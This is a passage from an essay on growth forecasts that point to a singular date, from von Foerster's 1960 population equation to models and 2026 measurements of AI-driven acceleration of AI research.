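The paper also calculates how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from population figures up to their own times. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. None of them had such figures, since scholars worked out most of the early ones much later. Run backwards, the formula puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. Von Foerster and colleagues offered that result in fun.

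The exact day was also a joke. The formula gave 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the data were also consistent with 2023 or 2030. According to a 1960 New York Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster searched the middle of this range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth that was also his birthday.

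The table compares the formula with United Nations figures.

| Year | Population by the formula | Recorded population | Yearly growth by the formula | Recorded yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.2% |
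| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

The population stayed close to the formula's totals for more than thirty years. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* points out that it was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The public health expert Harold Dorn had joked in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time, but his prediction turned out to be worse than the forecast.

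World population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), and by about 1975 it had fallen below the formula's rate. The formula still seemed to fit the population totals for another twenty years, because the very fast growth of the 1960s had pushed the real population above the formula's figure.

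The formula was bound to fail eventually. From 2002 it required the world's population to grow by more than 4 percent a year. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, grew at about that rate in the early twentieth century, but they had around ten children per family. By mid-2025 the world's population would have had to double in less than nine months, which is the length of a pregnancy.

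It failed much earlier and for a different reason, which is that women began having fewer children. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that women had about five children each on average in 1960 and have about 2.2 now. In what demographers call the demographic transition, better health first lowers death rates, so the population grows quickly, and then people choose to have smaller families. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

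### The retrospectives of autumn 2026

As the date approached, several writers revisited the paper and disagreed about what von Foerster had meant. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The economist Javier Birchenall, in *Science*, called the prediction's failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances".

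Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, thinks Birchenall missed the joke. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he says von Foerster wanted to show that nobody can predict a self-regulating system by extending its past, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced change on them.

The 1960 paper mostly supports Rocha. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote in its subtitle that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years, and they called for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population. This would have meant roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Birth rates have since fallen by almost exactly that much. But Cohen is also partly right, because von Foerster and colleagues thought the reduction would be extraordinarily difficult and discussed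 laws and heavy taxes on large families. China did use coercion, but in most countries birth rates fell without it, as children became more likely to survive, women got more schooling and contraception became easier to obtain.

Von Foerster's formula is a useful test case, whatever he intended by it, because it fitted the data well, had a plausible mechanism and appeared to succeed for three decades after publication. Few later curves that point to a singular date have as much in their favour.

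### Kurzweil's law and his chart of milestones

Kurzweil bases his case for acceleration on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, defines the law as "the inherent acceleration of the rate of evolution" and treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In his account, each stage produces the tools for the next. DNA led to brains, brains made technology, and people now use computers to design better ones. Kurzweil expects such processes to grow exponentially and says many show "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

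Even double exponential growth has no singular date, as Kurzweil accepts. Suppose output takes 50 years to double at first, and the growth rate doubles every ten years. A century later the growth rate is about a thousand times higher and output doubles every 18 days, but both are still finite.

His chart of milestones looks more like a hyperbola. It plots how long ago each event happened, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. If each gap is a fixed share of the time between the event and the present, events crowd together without limit as they approach the present. The singular date on such a chart is therefore whatever date the author chose as "the present".

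The blogger Kevin Drum extended the chart's line past the present, and Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He said that only a chart with an ordinary time axis can be extended this way, and only if new technologies are available to keep the trend going. He was right about the mathematics, so the chart cannot be evidence for any future date.

The chart may not be good evidence of past acceleration either. In The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asks whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. The chart treats the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animal first appeared, as the same kind of event as a modern invention. Kurzweil, in *One Half an Argument*, answers that adding more points only makes his trends clearer, and asks whether Lanier really thinks some calculating device of 1901 offered better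 value than those of 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can measure their calculations per second per dollar, but it doesn't help with milestones, which have no unit of measurement.

Kurzweil also used lists of milestones by other people, including Carl Sagan and the editors of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Much of this material came from Modis, who had collected it for a 2002 paper. Using several lists guards against one person's bias but not against a shared one, such as most people's tendency to remember the recent past in more detail.

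Someone in 1500 might have listed farming, writing, coinage, gunpowder, the mechanical clock and the printing press as milestones. The gaps between them shrink from roughly 6,200 years to 2,700, 1,450, 450 and 150, so this person could have predicted a singularity in the mid-sixteenth century. Modis's calculations also assumed that all the milestones were equally important. If the personal computer matters less than the origin of life, much of the acceleration disappears.

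### S-curves and what follows them

Modis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same milestones. He found that an S-curve, or logistic curve, could describe them too, with the rate of change now close to its peak. Well below its ceiling, an S-curve is almost impossible to distinguish from an exponential curve. When the exponential curve reaches 1, 10 and 100 percent of the ceiling, the matching S-curve is at 0.99, 9.1 and 50 percent. With data as rough as von Foerster's, nobody could see a difference until the quantity had passed about 7 percent of its ceiling.

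Modis cites US economic output, which he says no longer grows exponentially, as evidence that some trends are already slowing. He is right that growth has slowed, from about 3.5 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century to about 2 percent since 2000.

Kurzweil's main reply is that each S-curve describes a single technology, and when its progress levels off, another technology takes over. Computing went through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and its price-performance kept improving throughout.

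The theory of successive S-curves explains how growth can outlast any one technology, but it doesn't determine the overall shape of that growth. Suppose each new technology makes computers a thousand times faster before it levels off. If each takes 20 years, speed grows exponentially overall. If the first takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 20 + 10 + 5 and so on, and speed reaches infinity after 40 years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, growth keeps slowing but never stops. Which pattern occurs depends on when each new technology is ready, which the theory doesn't predict.

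Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, accepts that S-curves follow one another but says that slow periods separate them. Sometimes they do. The fall in DNA sequencing costs, for example, slowed after 2011. In other cases the pause is hard to find. The clock speeds of computer chips levelled off around 2005, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and total computing power kept rising quickly. Neither man has a general rule for predicting whether there will be a pause, and no second curve has taken over for world population so far.

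### From people to ideas and output

Von Foerster's group had only a loose idea of why larger populations should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact reason in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone benefits from all of them, because using an idea doesn't use it up. Kremer therefore assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

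He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history population grew until people could barely feed themselves. On this assumption, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, so population grew in step with technology. Together, the two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population. This is the equation with e equal to 1, almost exactly the value von Foerster's group had found in the data.

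Kremer looked for a test that didn't depend on one long series of guesses. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut several inhabited regions off from one another. If his theory was right, the regions that started with more land, and so more people, should have developed more technology and become more densely populated. By his figures for 1500, the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. The population of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out.

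Many historians now think the Americas had three or four times as many people as Kremer assumed, but this doesn't change the regions' order by population. The test is clever but covers very few regions, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

Kremer's full model doesn't lead to an infinite population, because he assumed that families have fewer children once incomes rise far enough. The question is then whether economic output, rather than population, is heading for a singular date.

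Robin Hanson, also an economist, thinks output grew in a series of exponential steps. His *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits such steps to two million years of world output. Output doubled roughly every 220,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 900 years under farming. Under industry it grew more than a hundred times faster again. Plotted over the whole period, a few such steps look much like a hyperbola. But the doubling time within each step is fixed, so output never reaches infinity, and growth within one step doesn't show when the next will start.

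Hanson noted that each period had multiplied output by a few hundred before the next began. If this continued, a new period might begin within the next century, with output doubling in days. He said the data suggested this only weakly, which is fair, since there have been just two such transitions.

David Roodman returned to a continuous curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He built random shocks into the equation, so that a bad century would delay later growth. Earlier researchers had mostly treated departures from the curve as measurement errors, but a plague that kills a third of the population changes what happens afterwards. Roodman fitted his model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In half of the simulated futures, output became infinite by 2047.

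Roodman didn't believe that output could become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than economists usually assume. When he added exhaustible natural resources to his model, output could collapse as well as explode. He also reported that growth was surprisingly fast in the nineteenth century and surprisingly slow in recent decades, compared with the model's predictions.

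Slow recent growth pushes the date back. In Roodman's fit, e was a little over one half. World output was growing by about 3 percent a year, so by the rule given earlier (1 divided by e times the growth rate), it would become infinite in about 60 years, around 2080. For that to happen by 2047, an economy of today's size would need to be growing about twice as fast. World output grew by nearly 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, and has grown more slowly since. Similarly, with von Foerster's equation, the growth rate diverged from the curve long before the total did.

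### Guesses about 5000 BC

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, questioned the evidence for all such curves in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Population figures from before about 1500 are largely guesswork, and output figures are worse. He argued that these data cannot show whether growth sped up steadily, as in a hyperbola, or in a few jumps such as the Industrial Revolution. If it came in jumps, the past gives little reason to expect growth to become infinite on any particular date.

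A small calculation shows how serious this is. Published estimates of world population in 5000 BC range from about 5 million to 27 million. If a hyperbola passes through two points 5,000 years apart, and R is the later population divided by the earlier one, the curve reaches infinity 5,000/(R^e − 1) years after the later point. The table gives the dates for three published pairs of estimates.

| Population in 5000 BC | Population in AD 1 | Infinite if e is 1 | Infinite if e is 0.5 |
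|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 170 million | AD 150 | AD 1040 |
| 18 million | 188 million | AD 530 | AD 2240 |
| 27 million | 300 million | AD 500 | AD 2140 |

With e equal to 1, as in von Foerster's fit and Kremer's simplest model, all three pairs put the singularity in the first six centuries AD. Lowering e to one half moves it by between 900 and 1,700 years. A curve fitted to dozens of points is steadier than one fitted to two, but many of the extra points are guesses. Most historians' estimates show that population hardly grew, or even fell, between about AD 200 and 600, even though it was then many times larger than in 5000 BC. If growth were hyperbolic, such a lull could happen only through very bad luck.

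Some of the data also depend on the theory they are meant to test. Hanson took his output figures from the economist Bradford DeLong, who had no records of what people earned thousands of years ago. DeLong estimated early incomes partly from population growth, using the Malthusian idea that populations grow faster when people are better fed. A model that links population with output will therefore fit these figures fairly well.

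Kremer's theory could still be true. More people probably did produce more ideas, and growth is certainly much faster now than it was in 5000 BC. But Garfinkel's criticism weakens the claim that growth followed one particular curve, and the singular date depends on that claim.

### When the reason for a curve stops applying

A curve that fits past growth well can show that growth tended to be faster when the population or the economy was larger. It can also give a rough forecast for a while, as von Foerster's did. But the data all come from a period when whatever caused the growth was still working. They can't show when it will stop, so a forecaster has to know the cause.

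Kremer's explanation is more useful here than a bare curve because it describes a loop, and people can check each part. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The last part failed in the 1960s. Food production kept rising, but parents in one country after another chose to raise fewer children as they grew wealthier. Someone watching birth rates would have known by the mid-1970s that the loop had broken, even though world population was still ahead of von Foerster's formula.

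The loop needs more researchers, and until now all researchers have been people, who take more than twenty years to raise and train. Alexander (2019) suggests that AI could restart hyperbolic growth by letting people turn money into research without that delay.

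## Whether machines that do research would speed up without limit

Good's intelligence explosion is a loop like Kremer's, with machines in place of people. Falling birth rates would not stop it, because a company can copy a program in minutes. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning about what such a machine would do next does not depend on when it arrives.

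### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides Good's argument into steps that people can accept or reject separately. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI within centuries.
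2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

All three hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely defeater. The cap on machine intelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed in 2026 would be a defeater.

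To support premise 1, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He was cautious about dates, though, and said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

Premise 2 depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, and neither is copying a brain one cell at a time, since a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible because developers can add data, enlarge the network or improve the learning algorithm. Today's AI comes almost entirely from machine learning, so this premise has held up well.

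Premise 3 comes from Good. Chalmers imagines a series of machines, each of which designs the next. If every machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who designed the first. This growth requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

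The series could still be slow. If each design takes two years, 49 machines take 98 years. Chalmers therefore considers a second process, the speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If each machine also thinks twice as fast as its designer, the designs take two years, then one year, then six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop this process, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them.

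### Doing without a scale of intelligence

Nobody has a scale on which one machine is exactly 10 percent more intelligent than another, and whether growth in intelligence looks exponential depends on the scale. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

Chalmers had anticipated this difficulty and offered a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, if better programmers can build systems that program better still. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as doing science. People have to test machines to find out whether it does.

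METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, has begun to test their judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research judgement has therefore not kept up with programming ability, which has grown very fast. The gap may close, but until it does, people have to supply the judgement.

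Walsh also objects that human intelligence is not a special threshold. It spans a range, and there is no obvious reason why a runaway process should begin when machines enter or leave that range. He is probably right, but the argument doesn't need a special threshold. Chalmers notes that a self-improving system could in principle start well below the human level. The feedback loop depends on how much of the research machines do, and that share can rise from none to all without any moment when machines become "as intelligent as people".

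Walsh also argues that speed alone does not produce intelligence, borrowing Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast and still cannot play chess. This is a good objection to the idea that faster chips will produce intelligence by themselves. It has less force once a program can do some research, because running it faster, or running a thousand copies, then yields more research per day.

Walsh argues that doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to do it, and he considers this among his strongest objections. Speech recognisers had become much better by 2016, but people, not the recognisers, had made all the improvements to deep learning, the method behind them. Similarly, people find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning.

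In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and test variations of a program. It found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by 1 percent. This is the kind of feedback Walsh said was missing, but a 1 percent gain will not cause an explosion unless many more follow.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself. If intelligence rises by 10 percent in one generation, 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, all the gains compounded raise it by only about 21 percent. Walsh gives a similar example, in which a machine improves itself forever but never exceeds double its original intelligence.

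Chalmers replied that small differences in ability can have very large effects. His example was Alan Turing, who helped design the computer, while an average person of the time would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the beginning of a field, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Thorstad is right that one example cannot support a claim about dozens of generations.

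Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the same effect in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). As Thorstad reports, they found that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but only by doing far more research.

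Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them. Even a slow fall in productivity would substantially reduce growth if it continued through many rounds of self-improvement.

Ideas get harder to find, but the supply of research can also multiply from round to round. In the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times while research increased eighteen-fold, so each doubling needed only about 14 percent more research than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, the doublings would have come faster and faster, even though each one needed more research.

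### A model with one decisive number

Economists' models of research make this comparison exact. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then assume that

growth rate of S = c × R^a × S^(−b)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent a describes how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If a is less than 1, the growth rate less than doubles, because researchers partly get in one another's way. The exponent b describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If a and b are both 1, software that is twice as good takes twice the effort to improve by the same percentage.

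As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, R rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b)

This is von Foerster's equation again, with e equal to a − b. The ratio r = a/b, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 (that is, if a is larger than b), is exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

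Suppose a is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.25, b is 0.8, and each doubling requires 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much research as the one before. The machines doing the research have become twice as productive, so each doubling takes 1.74/2, or 0.87, times as long as the one before. The second doubling takes 5.2 months, the third 4.5 and the fourth 4.0, and the total time approaches 46 months, at which point the model reaches infinity. If r is 0.8, b is 1.25, and each doubling requires 2.38 times as much research as the one before, so it takes 1.19 times as long.

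| Improvement in software | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32 times | 23 months | 30 months | 44 months |
| About 1,000 times | 35 months | 5 years | 12 years |
| About 1 million times | 43 months | 10 years | 82 years |
| About 1 billion times | 46 months | 15 years | 476 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, so we can't tell from Thorstad's evidence alone which column we are in. The columns also differ fairly little in the early rows. Somebody who saw software improve 32-fold in two or three years would need good records to know whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

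Several things would stop the growth in the first column before it became infinite. A chip can do only so many operations per second, so there must be a best possible program for any given task. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model AI research with a fixed supply of chips and assume that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over the research. Six factors of ten is about 20 doublings, which the first column reaches in its 44th month. A ceiling at that height would prevent infinite growth but still allow a millionfold improvement in less than four years. Returns would probably fall as software approached the ceiling, so the last part of the improvement would take longer.

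Experiments also take time. In the first column, the 25th doubling would take less than a week, but companies need weeks or months to train their largest models. Nobody knows whether a new learning method works until someone trains a model with it. Better methods would shorten the training, but each new model would still have to finish training before it could help design the next.

### Estimates of r

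Nobody has yet measured r for machines that do all their own research, because none exist. Economists instead compare how fast something improved with how fast research effort grew. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips give an r of about 5, since transistor counts doubled more than 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. Their figures for the productivity of the whole American economy give roughly a third. The two results lie far on either side of 1, so r in one field is a poor guide to r in another.

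AI software is harder to assess because companies do not publish how much research they do. The developers of the chess program Stockfish, by contrast, test and record every change, and Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated its r at about 0.8. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on several kinds of AI software in 2025 and concluded that r was probably above 1, though they were far from certain.

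In their later model, Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That gives a 60 percent chance that progress speeds up after AI takes over the research. They also estimate about a 60 percent chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years' worth. These percentages come largely from the ranges they chose, so someone who thought that AI software resembled chess programs would get much lower odds of acceleration from the same mathematics.

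Such estimates are also difficult because AI companies have increased their staff and computing power at the same time, and past figures do not clearly show which of the two produced the progress. If AI takes over the research, the amount of thinking could rise very quickly while the number of chips stays nearly the same.

### Thinking and experiments

Much AI research consists of training one model with a new idea and another without it, then comparing the two. Each comparison uses computing power, and a company does not get more chips by automating its researchers.

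Suppose research effort in the model instead equals T^s × C^(1 − s), where T is the amount of thinking, C is the computing power available for experiments, and s, between 0 and 1, is the weight of thinking. If AI does the thinking and C stays fixed, growth speeds up only if r × s is above 1. With an r of 1.25, s has to be above 0.8. If thinking and experiments have equal weight, r has to be above 2.

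Under this formula, extra thinking can still make up for missing experiments. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, the slowest step limits progress. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which a process takes ten hours and machines reduce nine of them to nothing. The last hour remains, so the whole process is only ten times as fast.

Research could still speed up with the same chips, because more efficient software would let them run more experiments. Good researchers also choose better experiments and stop hopeless ones early, and a machine could do both at any hour. However, some methods work only in very large models, so small experiments would never reveal them.

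Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in 2025 with data from four AI companies. They examined how much the companies had replaced computing power with researchers when the relative costs of the two changed. In one analysis, the two were easy to substitute for each other. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were hardly substitutable at all. The data are limited, and the answer depends on what counts as an experiment.

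### METR at Anthropic

For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR, an outside organization, looked for this feedback loop at Anthropic. Its staff examined benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on an index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

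Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That description is a little too broad, because the estimate concerns well-specified tasks with clear answers.

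*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

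Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company says it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was still free to share its highest-level conclusions and to say which findings depended on the hidden evidence.

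Commenting on the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns ahead. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong and that bottlenecks could still appear.

Davidson (2026) is more cautious, although he has argued for years that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility. In *Updates from METR report*, he divides the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour. More labour produces more total research effort, unless a lack of computing power prevents it. More effort produces better models. He considers the evidence strong for the first link, because a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in useful labour.

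On the second link, Davidson argues that the near-doubling of Anthropic's pace rules out the strictest bottleneck views, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power also grows faster. It does not rule out a bottleneck that appears somewhat later, the kind he had always found most plausible. He sees only slight evidence for the third link. He thinks that acceleration after full automation "could go either way", but he now expects full automation much sooner than before, and he expects it to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration.

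Davidson's distinction seems right. A new tool that doubled every researcher's output would double the pace of progress once, and the pace would then slow again as ideas kept getting harder to find. Such a tool would also produce the difference METR found between two periods. A pace that kept rising as the models improved, without a matching rise in staff or chips, would be evidence that r is above 1. Detecting such a rise would require several measurements like METR's, and METR has published one.

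### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, reports how much of the company's research AI can do. Staff gave AI agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

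These figures concern Davidson's first link, the supply of labour. They show that better models do more of the work, but not how much that work improves the next model. If research consisted of equal tasks done one after another, and agents did their share instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed, automating 23 percent of the tasks would make research 1.3 times as fast. Automating 46 percent would make it 1.9 times as fast, 90 percent ten times, and 99 percent a hundred times.

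On these assumptions, a steadily rising share makes research speed up more and more, whatever the value of r. People could easily mistake this for an intelligence explosion. This source of acceleration ends when machines do everything, and after that r determines whether progress keeps accelerating. By the same calculation, if both kinds of work are necessary, the 25 percent matters more than the 79 percent, because the tasks that agents do badly increasingly determine how long everything takes.

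Automated research also costs money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The agents run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments, so labour and computing power are harder to separate in practice than in the models.

### Doubling every 3.6 months

METR's best-known measurement, which covers models from many companies, is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

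Thorstad argued that exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear growth in performance, and invited believers in the singularity to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. The time horizon is such a measure, which is a serious problem for this objection of his. His example of chess ratings is also weaker than it looks, because the rating scale is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds.

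An explosion requires doubling times that shrink, whereas a constant doubling time, however short, produces exponential growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, horizons were growing at the same rate in November as at the start of the year.

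The post also explains the earlier increase without appealing to feedback. Companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes, and this spending could grow quickly because it started from a small base. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of the budget. Growth had not slowed by November. AI assistance may have made up for the expected slowdown, but the time horizon alone cannot show whether it did.

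Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports part of this explanation. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models in those subjects because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

Time horizons are also an awkward measure of feedback, because their doubling times could shrink for reasons other than machines improving machines. A person who can organise a month of work can probably organise two months, so the step from one month to two may be easier for a model than the step from one hour to two.

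### The proofs of November 2026

The most spectacular results of the year were in mathematics. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the algebraic classes VP and VNP are different. The proofs settle a question from the 1970s by showing that the permanent of a matrix is far harder to calculate than the determinant, a closely related quantity. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the most important result of the year in the field so far.

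The next day OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the main open problems in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under given limits. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts counts this problem as one of the two big ones in the subject. The new method is efficient, and the number of steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have.

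These proofs are overwhelming evidence of fast progress, but they are evidence of feedback only if they help to improve the next generation of AI, and so far most of them do not. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, does not make a machine learn faster. The VP and VNP result proves that a certain kind of fast method does not exist, which confirms one of Walsh's objections, that some calculations remain out of reach however clever the machine. A better method for linear programming could help in principle, but companies train neural networks by other means. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent reduction in training time is a much clearer case of feedback, though it was a much smaller achievement.

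Proofs can also help AI by serving as practice material. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, by letting it attempt millions of problems in a language that a computer can check. Each proof it found became an example from which it learned to find harder ones, so each improvement helped produce the next, as Chalmers's argument requires. This works because a program can reliably check a proof without anyone having to read it. Nobody has a program that can judge a new research direction in this way, and METR's staff had to read the models' proposed evaluations themselves to find out that none was useful.

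## How much of that speed reaches laboratories, factories and clinics

A computer can check a mathematical proof without human help, but no program can determine whether a new drug helps people with lung disease. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that every biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so an AI has to learn from feedback that is sparse, late and noisy. Most work in genetics, neuroscience and nanotechnology depends on such tests.

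### The bottleneck rule

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest takes as long as before. If a share p of the total time becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it holds for any series of steps that have to follow one another.

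Take an illustrative drug programme that lasts ten years, with three years of design and analysis and seven of testing and approval.

| What changes | Design and analysis | Testing and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Design 10 times as fast | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Design 100 times as fast | 0.03 | 7 | 7.03 |
| Testing twice as fast | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Both of the last two | 0.03 | 3.5 | 3.53 |

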